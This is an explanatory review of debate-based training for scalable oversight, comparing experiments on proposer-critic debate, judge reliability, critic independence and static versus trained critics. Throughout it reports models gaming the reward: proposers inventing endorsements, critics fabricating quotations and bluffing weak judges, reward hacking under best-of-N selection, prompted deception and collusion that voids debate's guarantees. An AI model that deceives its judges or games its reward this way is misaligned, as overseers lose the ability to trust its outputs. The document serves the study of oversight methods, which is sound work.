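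The 45 per cent is a share of a gap of less than five percentage points. If the debate peak had been one point lower, the share would have been 24 per cent, and if it had been one point higher, 67 per cent. The ceiling also comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.9987 that debate's peak is truly higher than RLAIF's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The four debate runs also differed in the critic's word limit or prompt, so they were not exact repeats.

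The debate and RLAIF runs differed more after accuracy peaked. As training continued, accuracy declined in the RLAIF runs but stayed close to its highest level in the debate runs. On a fuzzy task, where a developer has to guess when to stop training, stopping late would therefore reduce accuracy much less with debate.

The judge's MCC similarly fell steadily in RLAIF but stayed stable for much longer in debate. By 30 per cent of the way through RLAIF training, about 90 per cent of the proposer's solutions contained invented endorsements like those in the secretary problem. By 60 per cent, almost all did. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

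Proposers trained by debate still used shortcuts and occasionally called problems flawed, but they did not develop the other exploits. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These quibbles occasionally won a vote but seldom a majority.

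Kenton and colleagues suspect that debate reaches a higher peak because a reliable judge rewards mathematics for longer before persuasion becomes the easier way to earn reward. They have no detailed explanation for why the judge stays reliable or why accuracy levels off below RLVR's.

#### Tricks that transfer to new problems

Kenton and colleagues also trained on only a fifth of the problems. With RLVR, the policy earned much more reward on the training problems than on the validation problems, so much of what it learned did not transfer. The gap was smaller with the model judge.

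Learning to fool the judge seems to generalise more easily than learning mathematics, because a policy can add an invented endorsement to a solution to any problem, whereas a technique for bounding the roots of a cubic helps with only a few. Comparing rewards on familiar and new problems, a common check for overfitting, is therefore less useful, since a policy that has learned to fool the judge can do equally well on both. A fairly small number of hackable training problems could also teach a habit that the policy then uses everywhere.

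#### Testing for cycles

A steady win rate does not show when the players stopped improving, so Kenton and colleagues had proposers play critics from slightly earlier and later in the same run. Later proposers did better against a given critic until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and later critics did better against a given proposer until about 25 per cent. After those points, neither improved consistently, which fits with when the proposer's accuracy levelled off.

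The comparison showed no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues had feared, but it only paired players from points in training at most 5 per cent of the run apart. It could have missed a slow cycle, in which a late critic has forgotten how to answer a trick from much earlier.

### A weaker judge and the value of a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. This judge could hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely more on what the players told it.

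Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critique made the judge's MCC more stable, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer made it more stable still. The proposer's accuracy was also lowest without a critic and highest with the rebuttal, when it nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge, probably because its verdicts were already reliable without one. Elasky and colleagues had also seen little effect from rebuttals with untrained debaters.

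The weakened judge started with a lower MCC, but in debates with a rebuttal its MCC declined at about the same rate as the normal judge's did in debates without one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level for keeping the proposer accurate. A judge with a low but steady MCC gives a noisy signal that still favors correct answers, so learning is slower but does not reverse.

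The transcripts are less encouraging. In debates without a rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the proposer's solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were nearly all about copying mistakes. The weakened judge was easy to sway. When the proposer could reply, it answered in the same style and accused the critic of various failings, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. This may be because a direct contradiction between the players gives the judge something specific to check, such as whether a quoted line appears in the solution.

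### Players with instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training would correct a deceptive proposer, which they prompted to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and reach a wrong final answer. At first it often complied, though sometimes clumsily, as when one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

Accuracy started much lower than with the normal prompt but recovered to a similar peak. The judge accepted correct solutions more often than wrong ones, so attempts that ignored the instruction earned more reward and became more common. With the normal judge, solutions from late in training looked no different from those of a proposer that never received the instruction.

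RLAIF also corrected the proposer, so the improvement did not depend on an opponent. Debate again reached a higher peak than RLAIF and kept the judge more reliable. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer learned to ignore its instruction over about the first 20 per cent of training, then learned to hack the judge.

The critic's instruction to mislead was harder to remove. The critic was prompted to argue for whichever verdict was wrong, which meant defending the proposer's wrong answers and inventing flaws in its right ones. Defending a wrong answer would lower the critic's reward, but the ordinary reward already encouraged inventing flaws. With the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted many of them. Even so, the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as with an ordinary critic.

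Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that prompting a model to give wrong answers is a mild form of misalignment. The policy had no earlier training in giving wrong answers and faced no penalty for ignoring the instruction. Rewards that override a prompt might not remove an aim that a model has learned in training and can pursue selectively.

### Learning to persuade the judge of the truth

In the main runs, the critic stopped earning more reward fairly early. To find out whether it could do better, Kenton and colleagues fixed a set of solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained only the critic, using the reference answers. They tried two rewards:

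- The critic judges each solution itself and earns reward if its verdict is correct.
- The critic writes an argument and earns reward if the frozen judge reaches the correct verdict.

With the first reward, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, including on new problems, but with the second its reward rose only slowly. The critic therefore had much of the knowledge it needed, and the hard part was getting the judge to act on it.

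The judge may have been too unwilling to change its mind, or its votes too noisy, for the critic to learn which arguments worked.

To persuade the judge of the truth, a critic also has to do more than it does in ordinary debate. It has to support correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones, and it may have to show the right answer before the judge will abandon a confident derivation. Kenton and colleagues think this is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. If so, a critic under pressure to win will tend to find the judge's weaknesses before it learns to explain subtle errors.

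### Why critiques needed a word limit

The results above depended on critiques having word limits of 50 to 150 words. In preliminary runs without these limits, the critic won almost every debate because the judge tended to favour the longer text. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy collapsed.

When a critic wins every vote, all the proposals for a problem earn zero, so the proposer learns no mathematics from it. If the proposer still wins a few votes, they may depend more on style than on correctness. Both roles share one policy, so learning to write persuasive critiques keeps changing it and could damage its ability to solve problems.

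Long critiques still swayed the judge, even though its prompt included an instruction to ignore persuasive language and a warning that the critic's job was to find flaws even in a correct solution. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

The limit applied only to the visible critique, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. The limit reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used more bold type and occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

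The drawback of a word limit is that some true objections take more than 150 words to explain. Suppose a solution to a counting problem overlooks one case out of twelve. To prove this, the critic has to describe the missing case, show that it can occur, and show that the other eleven don't cover it. In 50 words, the critic may have room only to assert that a case is missing, which looks to the judge just like a bluff. A tight limit could therefore hurt careful critics more than dishonest ones, since an invented flaw needs no supporting argument.

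In the experiment, runs with different limits on critique length behaved similarly and reached similar peaks. But every limit was short, and so are solutions to competition problems. An objection to the design of a large program or to a research plan might need several pages, and a limit loose enough to allow this could bring back the long critiques that fooled the judge.

### Why the two experiments differ

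| | MATS experiment | Google DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder part of MATH | Similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination |
| Policy | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Room for improvement | Little, unless the policy's reasoning is cut short | Policy started slightly below 67% |
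| Limit on critiques | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Proposer accuracy | Rose, and beat consultancy with the weaker judge | Beat consultancy and stayed near its peak |
| Judge's verdicts | More and more correct solutions rejected | MCC stable for much longer than in consultancy |
| Critic's behaviour | Emphatic attacks on everything, sometimes after pretending to agree | Real gaps and quibbles with the normal judge, bluffs with the weakened one |

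Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the tasks differed. The Qwen model could already solve most MATH problems and judge most solutions to them. They think this is why the MATS researchers limited each turn to 768 tokens, which made the model perform worse than it could have. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, the policy still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

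Room for improvement matters especially for the critic, which gets little practice at finding real errors when nearly all proposals are correct. Harder problems give it more errors to find. Too little ability is also a problem, since Guan and Hou got no steady learning from models that could barely perform their roles.

The judge and the length of the critiques probably mattered as well. Speaking last cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's main runs, where the judge remained reliable. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, their critic began to bluff much as the MATS critic did. The two sets of results are therefore more consistent than they first appear. A weak judge that reads long critiques is easy to mislead, while a somewhat better judge that reads short ones is not. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each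 factor contributed.

### Whether the critic's honesty matters

Kenton and colleagues mostly do not mind whether the critic is honest, because developers keep only the proposer's first answer. They see the critic's advantage as the protocol partly working as intended, because the proposer has to write a solution convincing enough to survive whatever the critic says after reading it.

Two results support them. In the MATS experiment, proposals improved while the critic was attacking everything. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the proposer still improved against a critic instructed to deceive a weak judge.

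False objections can still do harm despite these results. Each one that succeeds takes reward away from a correct answer, and the collapse without word limits shows how severe the effect can be. Even a moderate success rate for false objections could change what the proposer learns. If the judge often mistakes an elegant shortcut for a gap in the proof, the proposer will learn to avoid such shortcuts, even when they are correct. This may only make solutions longer in mathematics, but in advice on a disputed policy question, it could teach a model to leave out any true claim that is easy to attack.

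A second concern is that the proposer and critic share weights, so the same policy learns to solve problems under one prompt and to invent quotations under another. Separate weights would keep the proposer from picking up the critic's habits. David Africa, who has competed in debating tournaments and run experiments on debate, warned in a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* that training a model to act as an aggressive debater might introduce bad tendencies into its other behaviour. The Google DeepMind experiment did not test the finished model for honesty outside the debates, so it offers no evidence either way.

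A dishonest critic would also be of little use after deployment. Developers who ran occasional debates to catch bad behaviour would get an alarming critique every time, whether or not anything was wrong.

Ignoring the critic's honesty therefore seems reasonable as long as the judge still favours correct answers by a clear margin, but on a fuzzy task developers could not check whether it does. Kenton and colleagues say that the critic's behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence" and list it among the main problems they want to solve.

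### Proposed remedies

The MATS researchers suggested simultaneous closing statements. In a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Ethan Elasky pointed out that this could still encourage both players to hold back arguments until the end. He proposed also requiring every argument to either appear in a player's first speech or respond directly to something new.

Elasky also mentioned *recursion payments*, an idea from Barnes and Christiano's 2020 work in which either player can give up some reward for another round. In the earlier example of last-mover advantage, a reply would be worth 0.50 to the proposer against a false objection and 0.05 against a genuine one. If another round requires giving up 0.10, the proposer will reply to the false objection but not the genuine one. The critic gains less from saving a false objection for the end, because the proposer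 is likely to reply. This works only if replies help the judge recognise false objections.

A more direct remedy is to penalise the critic heavily when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious. Suppose a false objection raises the critic's average reward by 0.25 before any penalty, and the judge recognises it as spurious 20 per cent of the time after hearing the proposer. The penalty must then exceed 1.25 for the objection to lower the critic's average reward. But the judge will also mistake some genuine objections for spurious ones. If it does so 10 per cent of the time, a penalty of 1.25 reduces an honest critic's reward by an average of 0.125 per genuine objection. The proposer would also have a reason to call every critique spurious. The penalty depends on the same judge that the critic has learned to fool, so it is least reliable for the deceptive objections that developers most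 need it to deter.

Training could also give the critic a reason to concede. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary debate runs, but the results were similar to RLAIF or worse. They don't describe the rules in detail, so other rewards for conceding might work better.

The MATS researchers were unsure whether such fixes would produce a robust protocol or whether each would only expose a subtler problem. Competitive debating gives some reason to doubt that the fixes would be enough. Elasky, a former competitor, noted that in the American formats where the pressure to win is greatest, debaters often do not debate the announced topic at all.

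## How independent the critic needs to be

In most of these training experiments, one model played both roles, so the critic attacked answers that it might have written itself. Whether this matters depends on what kind of independence a critic needs. There are four kinds:

- *Weights:* the proposer and the critic are separate models.
- *Information:* the critic does not see the proposer's private reasoning, and may not know who wrote the answer.
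- *Incentive:* the critic gains when the proposer loses.
- *Error:* the critic notices flaws that the proposer overlooked.

A developer can choose the weights, information and incentives when setting up a run, but has to measure from the results whether the critic's errors are independent. Kenton and colleagues, for example, used the same weights for both roles but hid each player's reasoning from the other and gave them opposing rewards.

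### What shared blind spots cost

Suppose a judge working alone misses the flaw in 20 per cent of wrong answers. A critic also misses 20 per cent, and the judge rejects an answer whenever either of them finds the flaw. If their misses are independent, the judge accepts 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of wrong answers. If the critic misses 80 per cent of the flaws that the judge misses, the judge accepts 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent. The critic finds 80 per cent of flaws in both cases, but it removes four fifths of the judge's mistakes in the first and only one fifth in the second.

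Extra critiques also help less when the critic shares the proposer's blind spots. Suppose a proposer gets 30 answers wrong. Twenty contain slips, which a critique misses 10 per cent of the time. The other ten come from a misconception the critic shares, and a critique misses these 90 per cent of the time. One critique per answer leaves 2 + 9 = 11 errors undetected. Three critiques leave about 7.3, nearly all of them misconceptions. If all 30 errors were equally hard to spot, with the same average miss rate, three critiques would leave only about 1.5.

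*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong answer as varying from one error to the next. A verifier can catch random errors very well and still miss many of the errors its own generator tends to make, so the paper argues that verifiers must be tested on their own generator's errors. By this argument, a critic's success at finding planted bugs may be weak evidence of how well it will catch its proposer's mistakes.

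### How similar the errors of different models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Part of the excess arises because some wrong options would tempt anyone, not just language models.

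Choosing a critic from another company helps only a little. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

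They also used some models as judges, each marking other models' answers against its own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones because it marked right answers it didn't know as wrong. A debate judge may do better because it reads an argument before deciding, but it starts with the same gaps in knowledge.

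Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. If each is right on 70 per cent of four-option questions, this is 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3)/3 = 0.52. If they actually agree 76 per cent of the time, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

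Nine judge models then decided, without reference answers, whether other models had answered hard exam questions correctly. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For instance, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a larger Llama model, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41 per cent).

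Similarity between models may also affect training. When a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels, it gained more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. Across 130 models, errors became more alike as accuracy rose, even between developers. Goel and colleagues note that these findings are correlations. Showing cause would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which is an open problem.

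Two other papers also found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, though lucky guesses explain part of that figure. Debate may have an advantage over voting here, because a lone critic with the right answer can win if the judge can check its argument.

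### Models assessing their own work

*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on critics that share the proposer's weights. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, including some they had written themselves. They made each judgement in a fresh context, without being told which model had written the answer. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were consistently higher when the verifier had written it, even after controlling for how lenient each verifier was and how hard each error was to detect.

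*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar pattern for written medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, even when the answers carried no names, and favoured models from its own family by about as much. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists when judges grade against a rubric, and that it is stronger when a judge recognises its own output.

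These findings call for some caution. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may accept its own wrong answer just because the problem is hard. A fair test compares how often the judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts equally bad answers from another model of similar ability. *Verification Mirage* makes a comparison of this kind, so its result is harder to dismiss.

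The bias may also depend on how the model expresses its answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, which removed differences in style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told who had made the selection. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship should therefore remove one source of bias, but style and shared beliefs would remain in the text.

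These studies asked for a neutral verdict, whereas a debate critic earns less if it approves of an answer, which may offset the bias. A judge has no such incentive. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the judge belonged to the same model family as the policy, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that people overseeing a superhuman system might fail in different ways.

### Why the critic has to try to win

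Debate's guarantees depend on the critic's incentives being independent of the debater's. In the prime-counting example, Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes up to 16, with four in the first half and three in the second. If Bob opposes her, he disputes the three, but if he cooperates with her, he disputes the four, which is the true count, and keeps choosing true counts until the judge confirms that 2 is prime. Every step the judge checks is correct, so it accepts the answer of seven.

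In the formal version of debate, the proposer's argument must hold up against every possible reply, but if the critic cooperates, it only has to hold up against one. The two players then act as a single prover giving a longer argument, and the judge can decide only problems in NP instead of PSPACE.

*RLAC* also needs a critic that opposes the answer, because it checks only one criterion. If the critic looked for a criterion that the answer meets instead of one that it fails, a biography with nine false facts and one true one would pass.

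Opposed rewards discourage this kind of cooperation because they always add up to 1, so the players can't both gain by colluding. But they don't make the critic competent. If the critic overlooks a flaw, the judge is left with the same impression as if the critic had hidden it. Shared blind spots can therefore undermine the guarantees even when both players are trying to win.

### A test with static critics

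A prompt can tell a critic to attack without any training. If that is enough, the policy could train only as a proposer, and the critic would never learn tricks that fool the judge. Gould and colleagues tested this possibility at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, by selecting among many samples instead of training. Their procedure, *nested best-of-N*, works as follows for each question:

1. Sample 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in longer debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique.
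2. Show the judge every exchange and record the probability that it answers "yes", the solution is correct, as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
3. For each solution, weight the critiques as if the critic had drawn m of them and kept the most damaging. The weighted average of the judge's scores is the solution's value.
4. Weight the solutions as if the proposer had drawn n of them and kept the one with the highest value.
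5. Add up the weights of the solutions that are actually correct. This gives the proposer's accuracy.

In a pool of N solutions ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the solution with rank k gets the weight

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above k, and the second is the chance that they all rank below k. With 50 solutions, the best one has a weight of 2 per cent when n is 1 and about 18 per cent when n is 10. When m is 1, every critique counts equally, so the critic is static. Gould and colleagues could therefore vary the pressure on each player separately without drawing new samples.

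The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered with a single word. Gould and colleagues also tried two other debaters and two other judges. They used 28 questions, drawn from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (formal proofs in Lean). They chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts. With rebuttals, the debaters' text cost about $500 per question.

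Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, it raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy, which is reward hacking without any training. Adding a static critic reduced this effect on the programming problems and the proofs, lowering the judge's scores and raising accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programming problems and puzzles but made results worse on the proofs.

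The longer text did not fully explain debate's better results. Gould and colleagues gave proposers without a critic as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the proposers with extra thinking did better on the proofs.

#### The null result

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of weighting them all equally, made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three benchmarks. It may have helped slightly on the programming problems with rebuttals, but the difference was within sampling error. Results were similar on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet got right only some of the time.

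Individual results varied around the average. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, mainly by finding an input on which the program fails. One of these problems asks for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer's formula was NM(NM + N − 1). One critique tested N = 2 and M = 1 and calculated that the true value was 6, which matches the formula. After reading this, the judge gave the solution a 59 per cent chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated 4 for the same case and said the formula was wrong. The judge's estimate then fell to zero.

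Both critiques got the arithmetic wrong. The first step reaches one of the two end points, and getting from there to the other takes four steps on average, so the true value is 5. The stronger critique was right that this input refutes the formula, but the judge accepted a faulty calculation. On another problem, even the strongest critique contained no working counterexample, and selecting for persuasive critiques lowered accuracy.

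A follow-up comment on the post separates two benefits of sampling more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique had little effect, except on programming problems with rebuttals. This makes the null result less surprising, because the static critic in the main comparison already benefited from averaging over a pool of 50 critiques per solution. A proposal in a training run may get only one critique.

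#### Limits of the proxy

Gould and colleagues consider the question open. Stronger selection puts more weight on fewer samples, so the estimates become noisier just where a benefit from the critic might appear. With rebuttals, accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles was also close to its ceiling.

Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so it cannot spread a trick from one problem to the next the way training spread the invented endorsements. The critics also could not reason privately, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. On the programming problems, letting the judge reason before voting raised accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little.

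### Critics that go stale

Three training studies found that a critic needs to change as the proposer does. In preliminary debate runs, Kenton and colleagues used frozen critics accessed through an API and got results similar to or worse than those with no critic. They conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. The main text reports this result in one sentence, without figures. An outside critic is frozen and also has different weights from a trained one, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of training.

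The ablation in *RLAC* is more informative because it compares a trained critic with a static version of the same critic. On programming tasks, the share of the static critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39. The static critic increasingly repeated small variations of its earlier tests. The generator's benchmark score rose only slightly more with the trained critic (1.8 points) than with the static one (0.6 points). In the biography experiment, the static critic was soon challenging facts that were true about 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the trained critic.

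Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, studied agents that shop online, carry out household tasks, run simulated experiments and search for information. The policy makes an attempt, an outside evaluator scores it, and a critic that sees the score suggests improvements. The policy then tries again. If the score rises from s to s′, the critic's reward is

log((1 − s + 0.1) / (1 − s′ + 0.1)).

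An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. This encourages the critic to keep looking for small flaws as the policy gets better. The table gives the scores for a policy with 4 billion parameters.

| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
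| Simulated experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Information search | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

A frozen critic helped on two tasks and hurt on the other two. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, it hurt only on the simulated experiments. On the shopping task, the smaller policy learned quickly with the frozen critic at first, then slowed and fell behind. Li and colleagues also found that the policy's typical failures changed during training, as did the trained critic's advice. On the shopping task, general guidance fell from 62 to 9 per cent of critiques, while comments on specific errors rose from 13 to 42 per cent.

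Unlike in debate, the critic and the policy here both gain from a better second attempt. A stale critic can do harm by giving bad advice that the policy follows, whereas in debate it could do harm only by misleading the judge or leaving a flaw unmentioned.

### What could explain the conflict

| Study | What decides whether a critique succeeds | How the proposer changes | Static critic | Optimised critic |
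|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gould and colleagues | Weak judge | Selection among 50 solutions | Accuracy generally rose | No clear further gain |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weaker judge that reasons | Full training | Similar to no critic, or worse | Higher and steadier accuracy |
| *RLAC*, programming | Tests | Rounds of training | Small gain | Slightly larger gain |
| Li and colleagues | Score of the next attempt | Full training | Mixed | Gain on every task |

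The length and strength of optimisation seem the most likely explanation. In the experiment by Gould and colleagues, the proposer's weights never changed, so it could not learn what the critic tends to miss, as it could in the other experiments. The frozen critic's early success on the shopping task and the decline in *RLAC* both fit this explanation. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) adds that a fixed verifier misses more as the model it checks gets stronger, because the remaining errors are subtler. A frozen critic could therefore fall behind even if the proposer never learned to exploit it.

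The judge may also matter. Gould and colleagues' main judge answered in one word and could benefit greatly from any competent critique, while Kenton and colleagues' standard judge could work through many problems alone. For that judge, an outside critic may not have met Elasky and colleagues' proposed condition that a critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic's reward may matter too, since a critic rewarded only by a judge can become more persuasive instead of more accurate, which may cancel some of the benefit of training it.

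Training both roles in one model also combines two effects. The critic improves whenever the shared policy does, and it is also trained to win. To separate these effects, a developer could prompt the current policy to act as critic but train that policy only on the proposer's reward. The critic would then keep up with the proposer without being rewarded for fooling the judge. None of the four studies reports such a run, so much of the benefit of a trained critic may come from its being up to date.

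### Practical choices

Opposed rewards have the clearest theoretical support, because without them a developer has no reason to expect the critic to expose a flaw. It is less certain that the rewards must be strictly zero-sum, because few experiments have tried other reward rules.

A static critic is a reasonable start for short runs or for testing a protocol. Averaging the judge's scores over several critiques may help more than searching for the harshest one, although the evidence is a follow-up to an experiment on 28 questions. In a long run, the critic should probably change with the proposer. A developer can decide when to update it by measuring how many of the current proposer's errors it still finds. This measurement requires problems with known answers, and a critic that keeps up on those may still fall behind on fuzzy tasks.

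The proposer and critic can share weights by default, because this keeps their abilities close. Occasional audits could use a second critic from another developer to look for blind spots that the proposer and first critic share. The second critic will probably find fewer of these than one would expect from another developer's model. No experiment here compares shared weights with an unrelated critic that trains equally long against the same judge.

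Hiding authorship from the critic and the judge has almost no downside and removes a known source of bias. The case for hiding the proposer's private reasoning is less clear. Hiding it stops the critic from following the same line of thought, but also removes evidence that the proposer guessed or used a deliberate trick. These studies did not test which effect is larger.
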